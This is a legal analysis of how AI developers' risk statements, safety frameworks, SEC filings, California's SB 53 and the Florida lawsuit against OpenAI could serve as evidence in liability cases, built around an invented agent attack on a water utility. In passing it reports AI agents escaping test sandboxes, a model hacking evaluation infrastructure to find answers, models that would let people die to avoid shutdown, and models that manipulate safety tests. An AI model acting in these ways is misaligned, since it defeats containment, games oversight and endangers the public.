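The result also depends on how the judge defines the activity. Amodei gave no time span, so the 1 percent in the higher case covers everything Anthropic might ever build. Suppose the company runs 100,000 agent tests in total and the danger is spread evenly among them. Each test then carries a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe and 0.1 expected deaths. The developer would define the activity as one test, and the plaintiff as years of building and running frontier agents.

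The plaintiff's description is more natural, since the law classifies blasting as a whole rather than each stick of dynamite. Still, it does not fully answer Weil's point that the relevant probability is the probability of harm from the particular system. An early chatbot and a skilled hacking agent may both come from frontier development, but they do not pose the same danger.

### How much weight the estimates deserve

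Plaintiffs can give a judge two good reasons to take the estimates seriously. First, the speakers know the technology better than almost anyone outside their companies, because they can see internal test results and unreleased models and know which safety problems their researchers have failed to solve. Second, they seem to speak against their commercial interest, because a warning of mass death can frighten customers and invite regulation. Some critics reply that the warnings are marketing.

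A developer is also in an awkward position when it dismisses fears its own leaders have expressed. When OpenAI tried to exclude Russell's testimony from Musk's lawsuit, it called him a "prominent AI doomer" and described his views as "speculative" and "alarmist". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* pointed out that OpenAI's own chief executive had signed the extinction statement. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a person can agree that extinction is a risk worth preventing and still reject Russell's account of it. But a judge who knew about the signature would probably be less receptive to the claim that Russell's views are alarmist.

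The developer's best reply is that none of the executives has published a method for reaching a figure. An airline can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of flights, but there has been no AI catastrophe to count. An executive who is an expert in building AI systems may know exactly how a model performs on a hacking test but lack the expertise to predict how often such models will kill people.

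The estimates also vary. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, and that Musk had put it as high as 20 percent. These figures are closer to Amodei's 25 percent than one might expect from guesses about an unprecedented event. But some are estimates of extinction and others of things going badly, and LeCun rejects the danger altogether.

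Converting the figures to annual risks makes the differences clearer. Hubinger's 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year if the danger is constant. Christiano's 15 percent over three years is about 5 percent a year, although he was writing about loss of control. Amodei's 25 percent cannot be converted without a time span.

A plaintiff can argue that the rough agreement among Amodei, Hinton and Musk makes their estimates more credible. This argument would be strong if they had worked independently, but people in the same small field read one another's essays and attend the same conferences, so they may be repeating a customary number.

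The most serious weakness for a strict liability claim is that the estimates cover the whole field and rarely assume reasonable care. Someone who expects a catastrophe because companies are racing one another may believe that a slower, more careful industry would be fairly safe, which would weaken the argument that the danger is unavoidable. Hubinger's comment that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence helps a plaintiff more here than his 10 percent estimate, because it suggests that even a careful company does not know how to remove the danger.

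### Russell's testimony about the numbers

Russell believes the danger is real, which makes his doubts about the numbers more damaging. In December 2025, before the trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers asked him under oath whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk. He replied, "that's the right question", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

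Russell said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. He gave the example of a 25 percent figure, which he attributed to the economist Daron Acemoglu rather than to Amodei. He did not know how Acemoglu had reached it, except that it was Acemoglu's "best guess" based on his understanding of the technology, safety research and the likelihood of regulation. Russell added that the numbers from Hinton, Amodei, Pichai, Hassabis and others were all in the same range. In his podcast answer, however, Pichai said only that the risk was "actually pretty high", so a lawyer who asked Russell for the source of Pichai's number might find that Pichai never gave one.

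Russell also explained that the calculation is so difficult because nobody fully understands how the systems work. He said the evidence so far is qualitative, such as signs that some models would let people die to avoid being switched off. Such evidence can show that something is wrong, but not how often it will lead to a disaster.

But Russell thought people could judge the risk unacceptable without knowing its exact size. He suggested that humanity would accept an extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million a year, and that nothing the executives had said gave reason to believe the real risk was anywhere near that low. Hubinger's estimate of roughly 1 percent a year is a million times higher. Even if he overstated the risk a thousandfold, the real risk would still be a thousand times Russell's limit.

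This is the best use a plaintiff can make of such a number, because the judge need only accept that the estimate is not wrong by an enormous factor. The developer can answer that a guess with no method has no known margin of error, so it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The developer can also say that Russell was describing what humanity should tolerate from the whole field, not whether one company's activity is abnormally dangerous.

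No court has settled that argument. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted its advisory verdict on May 18, 2026, and dismissed his claims.

### Why an admitted estimate may not be enough

A judge can admit an executive's estimate of the risk without deciding that it proves the claim. If a plaintiff's only evidence of the size of the risk is a statement about the future of AI, the plaintiff could still lose at summary judgment, because the statement does not connect the danger to the defendant or show how much risk remains after reasonable care.

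An expert can supply that connection but has to explain the reasoning. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Russell's opinion about catastrophe partly because it relied on other people's probabilities. In the same pretrial order, the court allowed his opinion about companies' incentives, which rested on his long experience and on evidence of massive private investment.

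The order also addressed a damages expert who had estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. OpenAI challenged his method. The judge found that he had adequately explained the range, which he based partly on Musk's share of the early funding, and said that the issue was not whether she agreed with him. An AI safety expert could therefore give a percentage, even a debatable one, if it were the expert's own and came from applying a sound method to enough facts.

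The residents' calculation is more promising if it starts with accidents during testing rather than with human extinction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer runs 5,000 hacking tests a year inside well-sealed networks and that, according to its logs, agents escape in 3 of every 1,000 tests, or 15 times a year. An expert in industrial control systems estimates that 1 escape in 50 leads to physical harm even when utilities are careful, so the developer can expect 0.3 harmful accidents a year. If each injures 60 people, the expected number of injuries is 18 a year.

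This calculation gives a far smaller total than the catastrophe estimates, but the residents could defend every step with evidence. To rebut it, the developer would have to explain why its own logs were misleading or why the residents' expert had overestimated the danger to utilities. The executive's 10 percent estimate could still help the residents by showing that the company's leader did not consider the danger trivial.

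Real incidents can supply some of the facts. Porcaro counted at least four breaches from the 2026 OpenAI test, and noted that the company took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the one at Hugging Face. He also described a model that tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's test infrastructure to find answers to an impossible task. These incidents show that agents can escape the environments meant to contain them, or at least try to.

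These incidents are less convincing as proof of a highly significant risk that remains even when developers take care. Porcaro himself writes that OpenAI tested its model with few safeguards, which makes the accident look preventable. The data taken was fairly harmless, and nobody was physically injured. The number of breaches also means little without the total number of tests, since four escapes in ten tests would be alarming but four in ten million might not be.

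There is better evidence that safeguards against misuse by customers have limits. Ramakrishnan quotes the UK institute's report that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although the best-protected models took longer to defeat. This suggests that even a careful developer cannot stop every determined user. The plaintiff would still need evidence of how much physical harm those users will do. Developers sometimes acknowledge a remaining risk in their own documents, which would help to provide that evidence.

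### Why an executive cannot concede the legal question

Suppose the chief executive had gone further and told an interviewer, "What we do is an abnormally dangerous activity." The residents could offer the remark as evidence that he thought the danger was large and hard to control. The remark would not settle the case, because the judge decides whether an activity meets the legal test.

In a case published by Maryland Courts, for example, a property owner blamed damage on pile driving for new townhomes at Baltimore's Inner Harbor. The trial judge, deciding a motion under the state's rule for overturning jury verdicts, ruled that pile driving was not abnormally dangerous. The owner then asked the appeals court whether that ruling was wrong.

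This division of labor is practical because a ruling that training frontier models is abnormally dangerous would affect every developer in the state, including companies whose leaders disagree with the executive. He may know a lot about AI but nothing about section 20, and he may have used "abnormally dangerous" in its everyday sense. The rule also works against developers, because a judge can find a company's agents abnormally dangerous even if its executive insists they are perfectly safe.

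Even a judicial admission would have limited effect on the legal question, because judges do not have to accept the parties' view of the law. If the developer admitted in its answer to the complaint that its agent could escape even the best-sealed test network, it could not later deny that fact, but the judge would still have to decide whether the resulting danger was great enough to be highly significant.

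## What safety frameworks and company filings add

The residents in the water utility case still need good evidence of the danger that remains even when everyone is careful. The executive's speeches do not provide it, but the developer's documents might. Large developers publish safety frameworks, as well as system cards that report a particular model's abilities and safety tests. A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about its risks.

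Safety frameworks and company filings avoid several weaknesses of the speeches. The company issues them in its own name, so nobody has to argue about whether a speaker had authority to represent it. They concern models the company has built or is building, whereas Amodei's 25 percent estimate covers the whole field. They also name particular harms, so a plaintiff harmed by a cyberattack can cite a passage about cyberattacks instead of relying on a general warning about extinction.

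Safety frameworks can also show who knew about a danger. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive must approve each report after seeing staff criticisms of the draft, and the board then receives the report and the criticisms. At least 200 employees get the unredacted final version. A plaintiff suing Anthropic could demand the full report and the criticisms in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

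### What the frameworks cover

Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had done so in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies often change these documents, so a plaintiff needs the version in force on the day of the accident. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, for example, was its ninth version.

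The table compares dated versions of three frameworks: Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automating research | Helping to make chemical or biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Helping to make weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulating people; automating AI research; undermining human control |
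| Level of harm | "Catastrophic" in the ordinary sense, such as a threat to human existence | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe", with no figure |
| What a threshold triggers | Safeguards that differ by threshold, and published analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release, and for the highest level during development too | Tighter security, and a review of the safety case before release |

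OpenAI's framework fits the water utility accident best. One of its cyberattack thresholds covers a model that can carry out complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. If the developer in the residents' case had adopted that threshold and found that its agent crossed it, the company could hardly argue that an attack on a utility was unimaginable.

The developer would argue that a framework concerned with thousands of deaths does not address sixty injuries. That argument is weak on foreseeability, because an agent that can attack many utilities can attack one. It is stronger on the size of the risk, since the company may have considered the extreme case without estimating how often smaller accidents would happen.

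Anthropic's thresholds for weapons are unusually specific. One covers AI that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Another covers AI that could replace scarce world-leading specialists in creating a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A judge can learn far more about severity from that comparison than from "really, really badly." But none of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so the policy would be less useful in a case like the residents'.

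### The danger left after safeguards

For a strict liability claim, the most useful part of Anthropic's policy may be its promise to analyze "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". The test in section 20 of the Third Restatement is almost the same, except that it is based on the risk that would remain if everyone took reasonable care, rather than the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards. If those safeguards fell short of reasonable care, some of the leftover risk would be a matter for negligence law.

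Anthropic expects to keep individuals and small teams from using its models to cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot guarantee this because attackers keep adapting. It also offers no guarantee against sabotage by its models because, it says, they may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

The lack of a guarantee proves little, since no carmaker guarantees that its cars will never crash. The concern about testing is better evidence, because if models can manipulate the tests, even a careful developer may not know how dangerous the models are.

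OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are less explicit. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's reviews are meant to show that risks have been reduced to a manageable level. Both standards imply that some danger remains, but neither quantifies it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why developers rarely set numerical limits on the harm a model may cause. Estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that companies limit what a model can do instead. Older industries have better data and do set numerical limits. American aviation regulators want the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to be at most one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death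 a year.

A developer without such a limit still accepts some risk whenever it releases a model. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. If that actor were certain to use the weapon and kill a million people, the release would cause 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths. A plaintiff would need an expert to estimate such a figure because it cannot be taken from a framework.

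Anthropic's risk reports could provide stronger evidence. The company has committed to acknowledging when it believes a model poses "significant risks in absolute terms", even if other developers' models account for most of the danger. If it wrote that about an agent that later injured someone, the plaintiff would have something close to an admission that the risk was highly significant. A judge would still have to decide whether a risk the company called "significant" was significant enough for section 20.

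### Safeguards a developer recommends but does not promise

Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also included a commitment to pause. Since February 2026, the policy has listed Anthropic's own plans separately from its "ambitious" recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

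A plaintiff could argue that Anthropic wrote down what would keep catastrophic risk low and then declined to promise to do it. Anthropic would naturally reply that the recommendations go beyond reasonable care. That would help it against a negligence claim, but the plaintiff would have a better strict liability claim if the danger stays high unless developers do more than reasonable care requires.

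Anthropic could instead argue that the recommended measures amount to reasonable care by the whole industry. Section 20 counts the care of all actors, so the remaining risk would then be smaller. But the company would struggle to defend itself against negligence claims over any of those measures it had not taken.

### Warnings to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, applying to sell shares to the public. Such a filing must include "risk factors", which describe what could make the investment lose value. Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

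Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Someone injured by an AI agent would find more use in a less dramatic passage, quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, in which the company says that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

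Anthropic's second amended filing, dated November 10, includes a risk factor on insurance. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites page 53 for the claim that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, had already reported this warning from the October filing, although the complaint presents it as something Anthropic said "just this week".

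The complaint's summary also leaves out part of the warning. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the filing describes losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. Insurers lack capacity if a loss is too large for them to pay, and expertise if they do not know what premium to charge. Only insufficient capacity is evidence of severity, and neither shows that the incident is likely.

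Anthropic could say that it listed these risks to comply with securities law. A company can be liable to investors for leaving out an important risk, so it has good reason to list remote ones. The filing also describes risks to shareholders, which do not always come from the company's own products. For example, Anthropic warned that an incident involving any company's frontier AI could hurt its business.

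Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, agrees that such filings are mostly boilerplate but thinks this one understates the danger. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. If he is right, Anthropic had a commercial reason to sound less worried than it was, which makes the warnings it did give more credible.

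The filing is good evidence that Anthropic recognized the danger. A company that told investors its agents could act harmfully without human intervention cannot easily argue in court that such harm was unforeseeable. But the filing doesn't help much in judging how large the danger is, because "could" covers both a one-in-three chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

A lawyer should also check later versions. The October cover page says the information is incomplete and may change, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 17. If Anthropic removed a warning, the earlier filing would still show what it had said, but the company could explain the change.

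### A threshold met on expectation

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the November 10 filing also contains Anthropic's formal finding that its own research had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The first amended filing, eight days earlier, had said that the company "may imminently meet" that threshold. Anthropic based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its general pace of progress, not on the performance of its current models.

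The policy allows this because the test is whether Anthropic will "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automating research accounts for much of the doubling. The company defines a doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one. In its example, the combined effect of more computing power and better algorithms grows ninefold in a normal year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), because the second year's growth builds on the first.

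On November 9, the day before the filing, Anthropic published a system card in which it said it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. A lawyer who quoted only the filing could mislead a judge into thinking Anthropic had already released a model that doubled the pace of progress.

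A plaintiff could use the finding as a dated, considered record of what the company expected. There was also an earlier sign in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that a related threshold was becoming harder to rule out, and that ruling it out required more subjective judgments than it would like.

But the finding predicts faster research, not injuries. Anthropic partly connects the two in the policy, where it says that such acceleration could make all the other dangers it lists develop very quickly. A plaintiff would still have to show that the particular agent was dangerous. Someone injured before November 2026 would also have to prove that the company had expected the acceleration before announcing it.

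METR, an outside organization, used internal data from Anthropic the same month to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had understated the acceleration.

That review would help a plaintiff most if Anthropic relied on the August report to show how carefully it tracks danger. METR does not speak for Anthropic, so a plaintiff would probably need METR's researchers to testify. Anthropic could answer that its pace was hard to measure while it was changing, and that a company trying to hide the acceleration would not have given its data to an outside evaluator.

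### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish summaries of risk assessments before releasing powerful new models.

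The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind. These include a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading its developer's control, and a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

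The water utility accident appears to fit the statutory definition. An unsupervised agent attacked a control system and injured sixty residents, which is above the definition's threshold if all or nearly all of their burns count as serious. The definition therefore matches the residents' injuries much more closely than any statement about extinction does.

The residents could argue that a developer that publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risk has accepted that the risk is foreseeable, because California law defines catastrophic risk as foreseeable. The plans also name the relevant dangers. Anthropic's plan covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control and several kinds of weapons.

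The developer can reasonably answer that the law uses "foreseeable" to limit which risks it covers, not to state that any model poses one. A hotel that posts a fire escape plan because the law requires it has not admitted that its building is likely to burn. The developer could add that the state chose the topic and the vocabulary, so the document is weak evidence of what the company believed.

The residents could reply that the law sets the topics a company must address but leaves the company to decide what to say about them. The hearsay rules also don't exclude a party's statement merely because a law required it. Anthropic would have particular difficulty arguing that California dictated what it said, because it wrote in its endorsement that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed.

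The developer is right that it concedes very little merely by publishing a framework, but it can concede a great deal by reporting a specific finding in one. If a developer reported that its agent could break into industrial control systems unaided, that would be strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable, whether or not a law required the report. It would be weaker evidence that the risk was "highly significant", because "material" is a lower standard.

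Lawyers should also treat the documents separately. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as SB 53 defines it. A plaintiff can therefore read the statute's phrase "foreseeable and material" into the company's California compliance plan but not into that policy.

The residents could not sue under SB 53, since only the state's attorney general can seek its penalties, but they might still benefit from the documents it requires. Developers must give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Because the agent was running on the developer's own servers, those summaries and the assessments behind them may be more useful than anything the company published.

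Obeying the statute would not defeat a negligence claim either. The Third Restatement treats compliance with a safety law as evidence of care, but a jury may decide that a reasonable company would have done more. Congress could change this by overriding state tort law. In its policy proposals, Anthropic opposed interpreting a federal AI law as displacing such claims.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A report written that soon may be more candid than one lawyers have revised for weeks, but it is also more likely to contain mistakes.

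### How a developer can use its own framework

A safety framework can be part of a developer's defense against a negligence claim, because it suggests that the company looked for dangers and planned for them. Anthropic has already used its scaling policy this way in public. When Coxon accused it of gambling with people's lives, it cited that policy and its safety tests, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

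*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that careful developers should welcome documentation. It cites research on nuclear security, including interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. But after an accident, the developer would need employee testimony and logs, not just a plan, to show that its safeguards were running that day.

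Matching the rest of the industry isn't a complete defense either. Kierans and colleagues recall a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. The residents could likewise argue that a developer was at fault for sealing its test network only as well as its competitors did, if better protection was cheap.

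A developer can also explain that a threshold is a precaution, not a forecast. Staff use it to decide when to add safeguards, and a sensible company sets it low enough to leave time to act, as Anthropic did when it decided to count expected acceleration. When a developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold, it admits something about the model's abilities but does not predict that anyone will be hurt.

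### When a developer breaks its own rules

The residents' negligence claim would look much stronger if the developer had ignored its framework, for example if staff had tested hacking agents on internet-connected machines when the framework limited those tests to offline ones.

Most courts hold that a company's internal rules do not set the legal standard of care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (Indiana Supreme Court, 2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a Wal-Mart garden area and sued. The trial judge told jurors that Wal-Mart's safety manuals tended to show what the company itself recognized as ordinary care. After the jury found for the customer, the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may demand more of its employees than the law does, and that the law should not discourage it from doing so.

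An organization's safety rules can still be evidence, even if breaking one is not automatically negligent, because they reflect its informed judgment about which precautions are practical. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (Supreme Court of California, 1968), which arose from a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the court held that the jury should have seen the police department's bulletins on driving in such situations.

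How much a broken rule proves depends on the rule's purpose. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days later than its own policy required. A sensible jury would not call that delay alone careless. A broken promise to disconnect hacking agents from the internet would be stronger evidence, because the promise is meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened. The promise would also show that the developer knew of the precaution and considered it workable.

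### Safeguards added after the accident

The developer will probably strengthen its framework after the accident. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents the residents from using a later safety measure to prove that the company was negligent or otherwise culpable, or that a product was defective or needed a warning. Without such a rule, a company might hesitate to fix a danger because the fix could look like an admission of fault.

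Rule 407 protects only measures taken after the injury. If the developer had tightened its rules in August 2026, following the Hugging Face incident, and the residents were hurt in October, Rule 407 would not exclude evidence of the August changes, which would show what the company had learned by then. It would normally exclude evidence of a safeguard adopted in November.

Even then, if the developer claimed that nobody could have isolated the test machines, the residents could use the November safeguard to show that the developer did so a month later. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule excludes evidence of the repair but not of the investigation that led to it. The jury might therefore see a developer's published account of how its agent escaped, without the list of improvements at the end.

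Rule 407's effects are less predictable under strict liability. The rule does not mention abnormally dangerous activities. California's version covers only negligence and "culpable conduct", and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court refused to apply it to a strict liability claim over a vehicle's gearbox, which the manufacturer had switched from aluminum to iron after the accident.

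On the residents' strict liability claim, though, the developer rather than the residents may want to discuss the new safeguard, because a successful repair suggests that reasonable care can remove the danger. That would be risky, because if the developer told the judge that isolating the machines had been easy and then told the jury that no practical precaution existed, the residents could use the repair to contradict it.

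### The plaintiff's dilemma

The residents can use a safety framework to help prove that the developer ignored an effective safeguard. That proof helps their negligence claim but hurts their strict liability claim, so they have to choose which one to emphasize.

In the earlier invented example, 15 escapes a year caused an average of 18 injuries. Suppose the disconnected machines promised in the framework would have cut escapes to 1 in 10,000 tests, or 0.5 a year. Expected injuries would have fallen in proportion, from 18 to 18 × 0.5/15 = 0.6 a year.

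If reasonable care required disconnecting the machines, the residents have an excellent negligence claim, because a precaution the company had already described would have prevented 29 of every 30 expected injuries. But the remaining risk under section 20 would then be 0.6 injuries a year instead of 18, and a judge might not find that highly significant. If disconnecting the machines went beyond reasonable care, perhaps because it would have made the tests useless, the negligence claim would be weaker and the remaining risk would still be 18 injuries a year.

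The residents can wait until they have seen the developer's records to choose between strict liability and negligence. If the developer followed its framework and the agent escaped anyway, they should emphasize strict liability and cite any passage where the developer acknowledged that its safeguards might fail. If employees skipped a safeguard, negligence is the safer claim.

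## How pending lawsuits use the statements

The residents in the water utility case are suing over burns they have already suffered. In the real lawsuits that rely most on developers' warnings, the plaintiffs mainly want a judge to prevent a disaster. They are suing under consumer protection law and for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a public right, such as the right to use a road or river.

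These suits are at an early stage. As of early December 2026, no judge in any of them appears to have decided whether an executive's warning proves anything about the danger. The one reported ruling concerned which court should hear Florida's case.

### Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable although it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged suicides and helped killers plan their crimes. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of negligence, breaking Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, failing to warn the public, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance.

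Altman's 2015 blog post appears in paragraph 135 of the complaint, in a part about his honesty. Uthmeier alleges that Altman promised scientists a future of plenty while recognizing that "his project could lead to an extinction level event". He then quotes the passage in which a machine wipes people out through indifference. But the post predates OpenAI and concerns superhuman machines in general, so it shows what Altman believed about the technology rather than about OpenAI.

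Florida can still offer the post against Altman, who is a defendant, but not so easily against the company.

The quotation also fits poorly with the rest of the complaint. Uthmeier alleges that the public cannot reasonably avoid ChatGPT's dangers because the defendants make no effort to disclose them. When he announced the suit in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, he also accused OpenAI of concealing serious risks. OpenAI can reply that the speaker did not conceal the risk of human extinction, since he warned about it on his own blog.

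Uthmeier's best answer is that the blog post and the advertisements concern different dangers. A parent who has read that superhuman AI might one day kill everyone still has no reason to expect a chatbot to help a depressed teenager write a suicide note.

OpenAI's reassurances matter more to Florida's consumer claim than its warnings do. To show that the company misled customers, the state needs a statement, such as the claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and evidence that the statement was false. Altman's warnings about extinction provide little help with either.

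### Which court has the Florida case

News reports have placed the case in both state and federal court because it has moved between them. Uthmeier filed it in the state circuit court for Highlands County. OpenAI fought to keep it away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, and the case went to federal court. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported on September 14 that a federal judge in Fort Pierce had sent it back.

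Uthmeier disclaimed every federal claim in the complaint and cited the federal children's privacy law only as a standard for judging OpenAI's conduct under Florida law. A separate suit by the family of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting is in federal court.

Because the case returned to Highlands County, Florida's evidence rules apply. They admit employees' statements against an employer more readily than California's do, so Uthmeier can make more use of what OpenAI's researchers write online than a plaintiff in a San Francisco state court could.

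### The motion to stop development

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that would, while the case continues, bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked the court to make OpenAI keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT, stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations and using first-person language, and stop misrepresenting its safety and accuracy.

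The warnings about catastrophe have a much larger role in the motion than in the passage on Altman's honesty. Rohrer (2026), in *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development*, quotes Uthmeier's argument that ChatGPT is a service that "Defendants themselves concede poses an existential risk to the continued survival of humankind". Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, reports that Uthmeier has also said OpenAI admitted it cannot regulate its own technology.

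These remarks are at most party admissions, which do not bind OpenAI in court. Uthmeier's summary also goes further than the best-known statements by OpenAI's leaders. Altman signed a sentence about AI in general that names no product, and Pachocki's essay never mentions extinction. A more careful lawyer could still open a motion strongly by writing that OpenAI's chief executive has called extinction from AI a risk worth preventing, and that its chief scientist doubts that developers can safely keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

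Uthmeier also relies on Christiano's warning about losing control of AI. As Rohrer reports the quotation, Christiano did not think that "(OpenAI)" was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His original sentence was about the industry, including OpenAI, so the shortened version seems to criticize OpenAI alone. Uthmeier's lawyers should show the judge the full sentence before OpenAI does.

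Florida has one advantage in using Christiano's post because it sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the operating companies. Christiano sits on the foundation's safety committee, so the post arguably concerned his duties there. The foundation could respond that he wrote the post when he joined and was describing views he had formed as an outsider.

A more basic problem with the motion's quotation from Coxon is that Rohrer describes him as a former OpenAI researcher, when he had just left Anthropic. His remark that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" seems to fit section 20 closely, but it is not an admission by OpenAI, and Florida would probably need him to testify.

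The incidents Uthmeier cites are better evidence than the quotations, because they involve OpenAI's own agents. Besides the Hugging Face breach, they include an attack on the software service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and unauthorized access to an Australian health statistics portal. Uthmeier also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

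Slashdot quotes Uthmeier's argument that only "the grace of the Almighty" has kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid. An attack on a water supply is what injured the residents in the invented case. Uthmeier argues that such an accident could happen, but also acknowledges that it hasn't happened yet.

### Has OpenAI asked for the order?

Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed what he is asking for. He writes that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering toward it. In a video about the motion, Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

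The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can sincerely want rules for all developers and still oppose an order that stops only its own work. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards, and the signatories of the July employees' letter asked the US government to support an international effort. Both proposals would apply to many developers.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, took roughly that position in a statement to Axios. He said the company was committed to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", and that safe development starts with what companies do themselves. This was a public comment, not a legal answer to the motion, and he did not dispute the warnings in the remarks Axios quoted.

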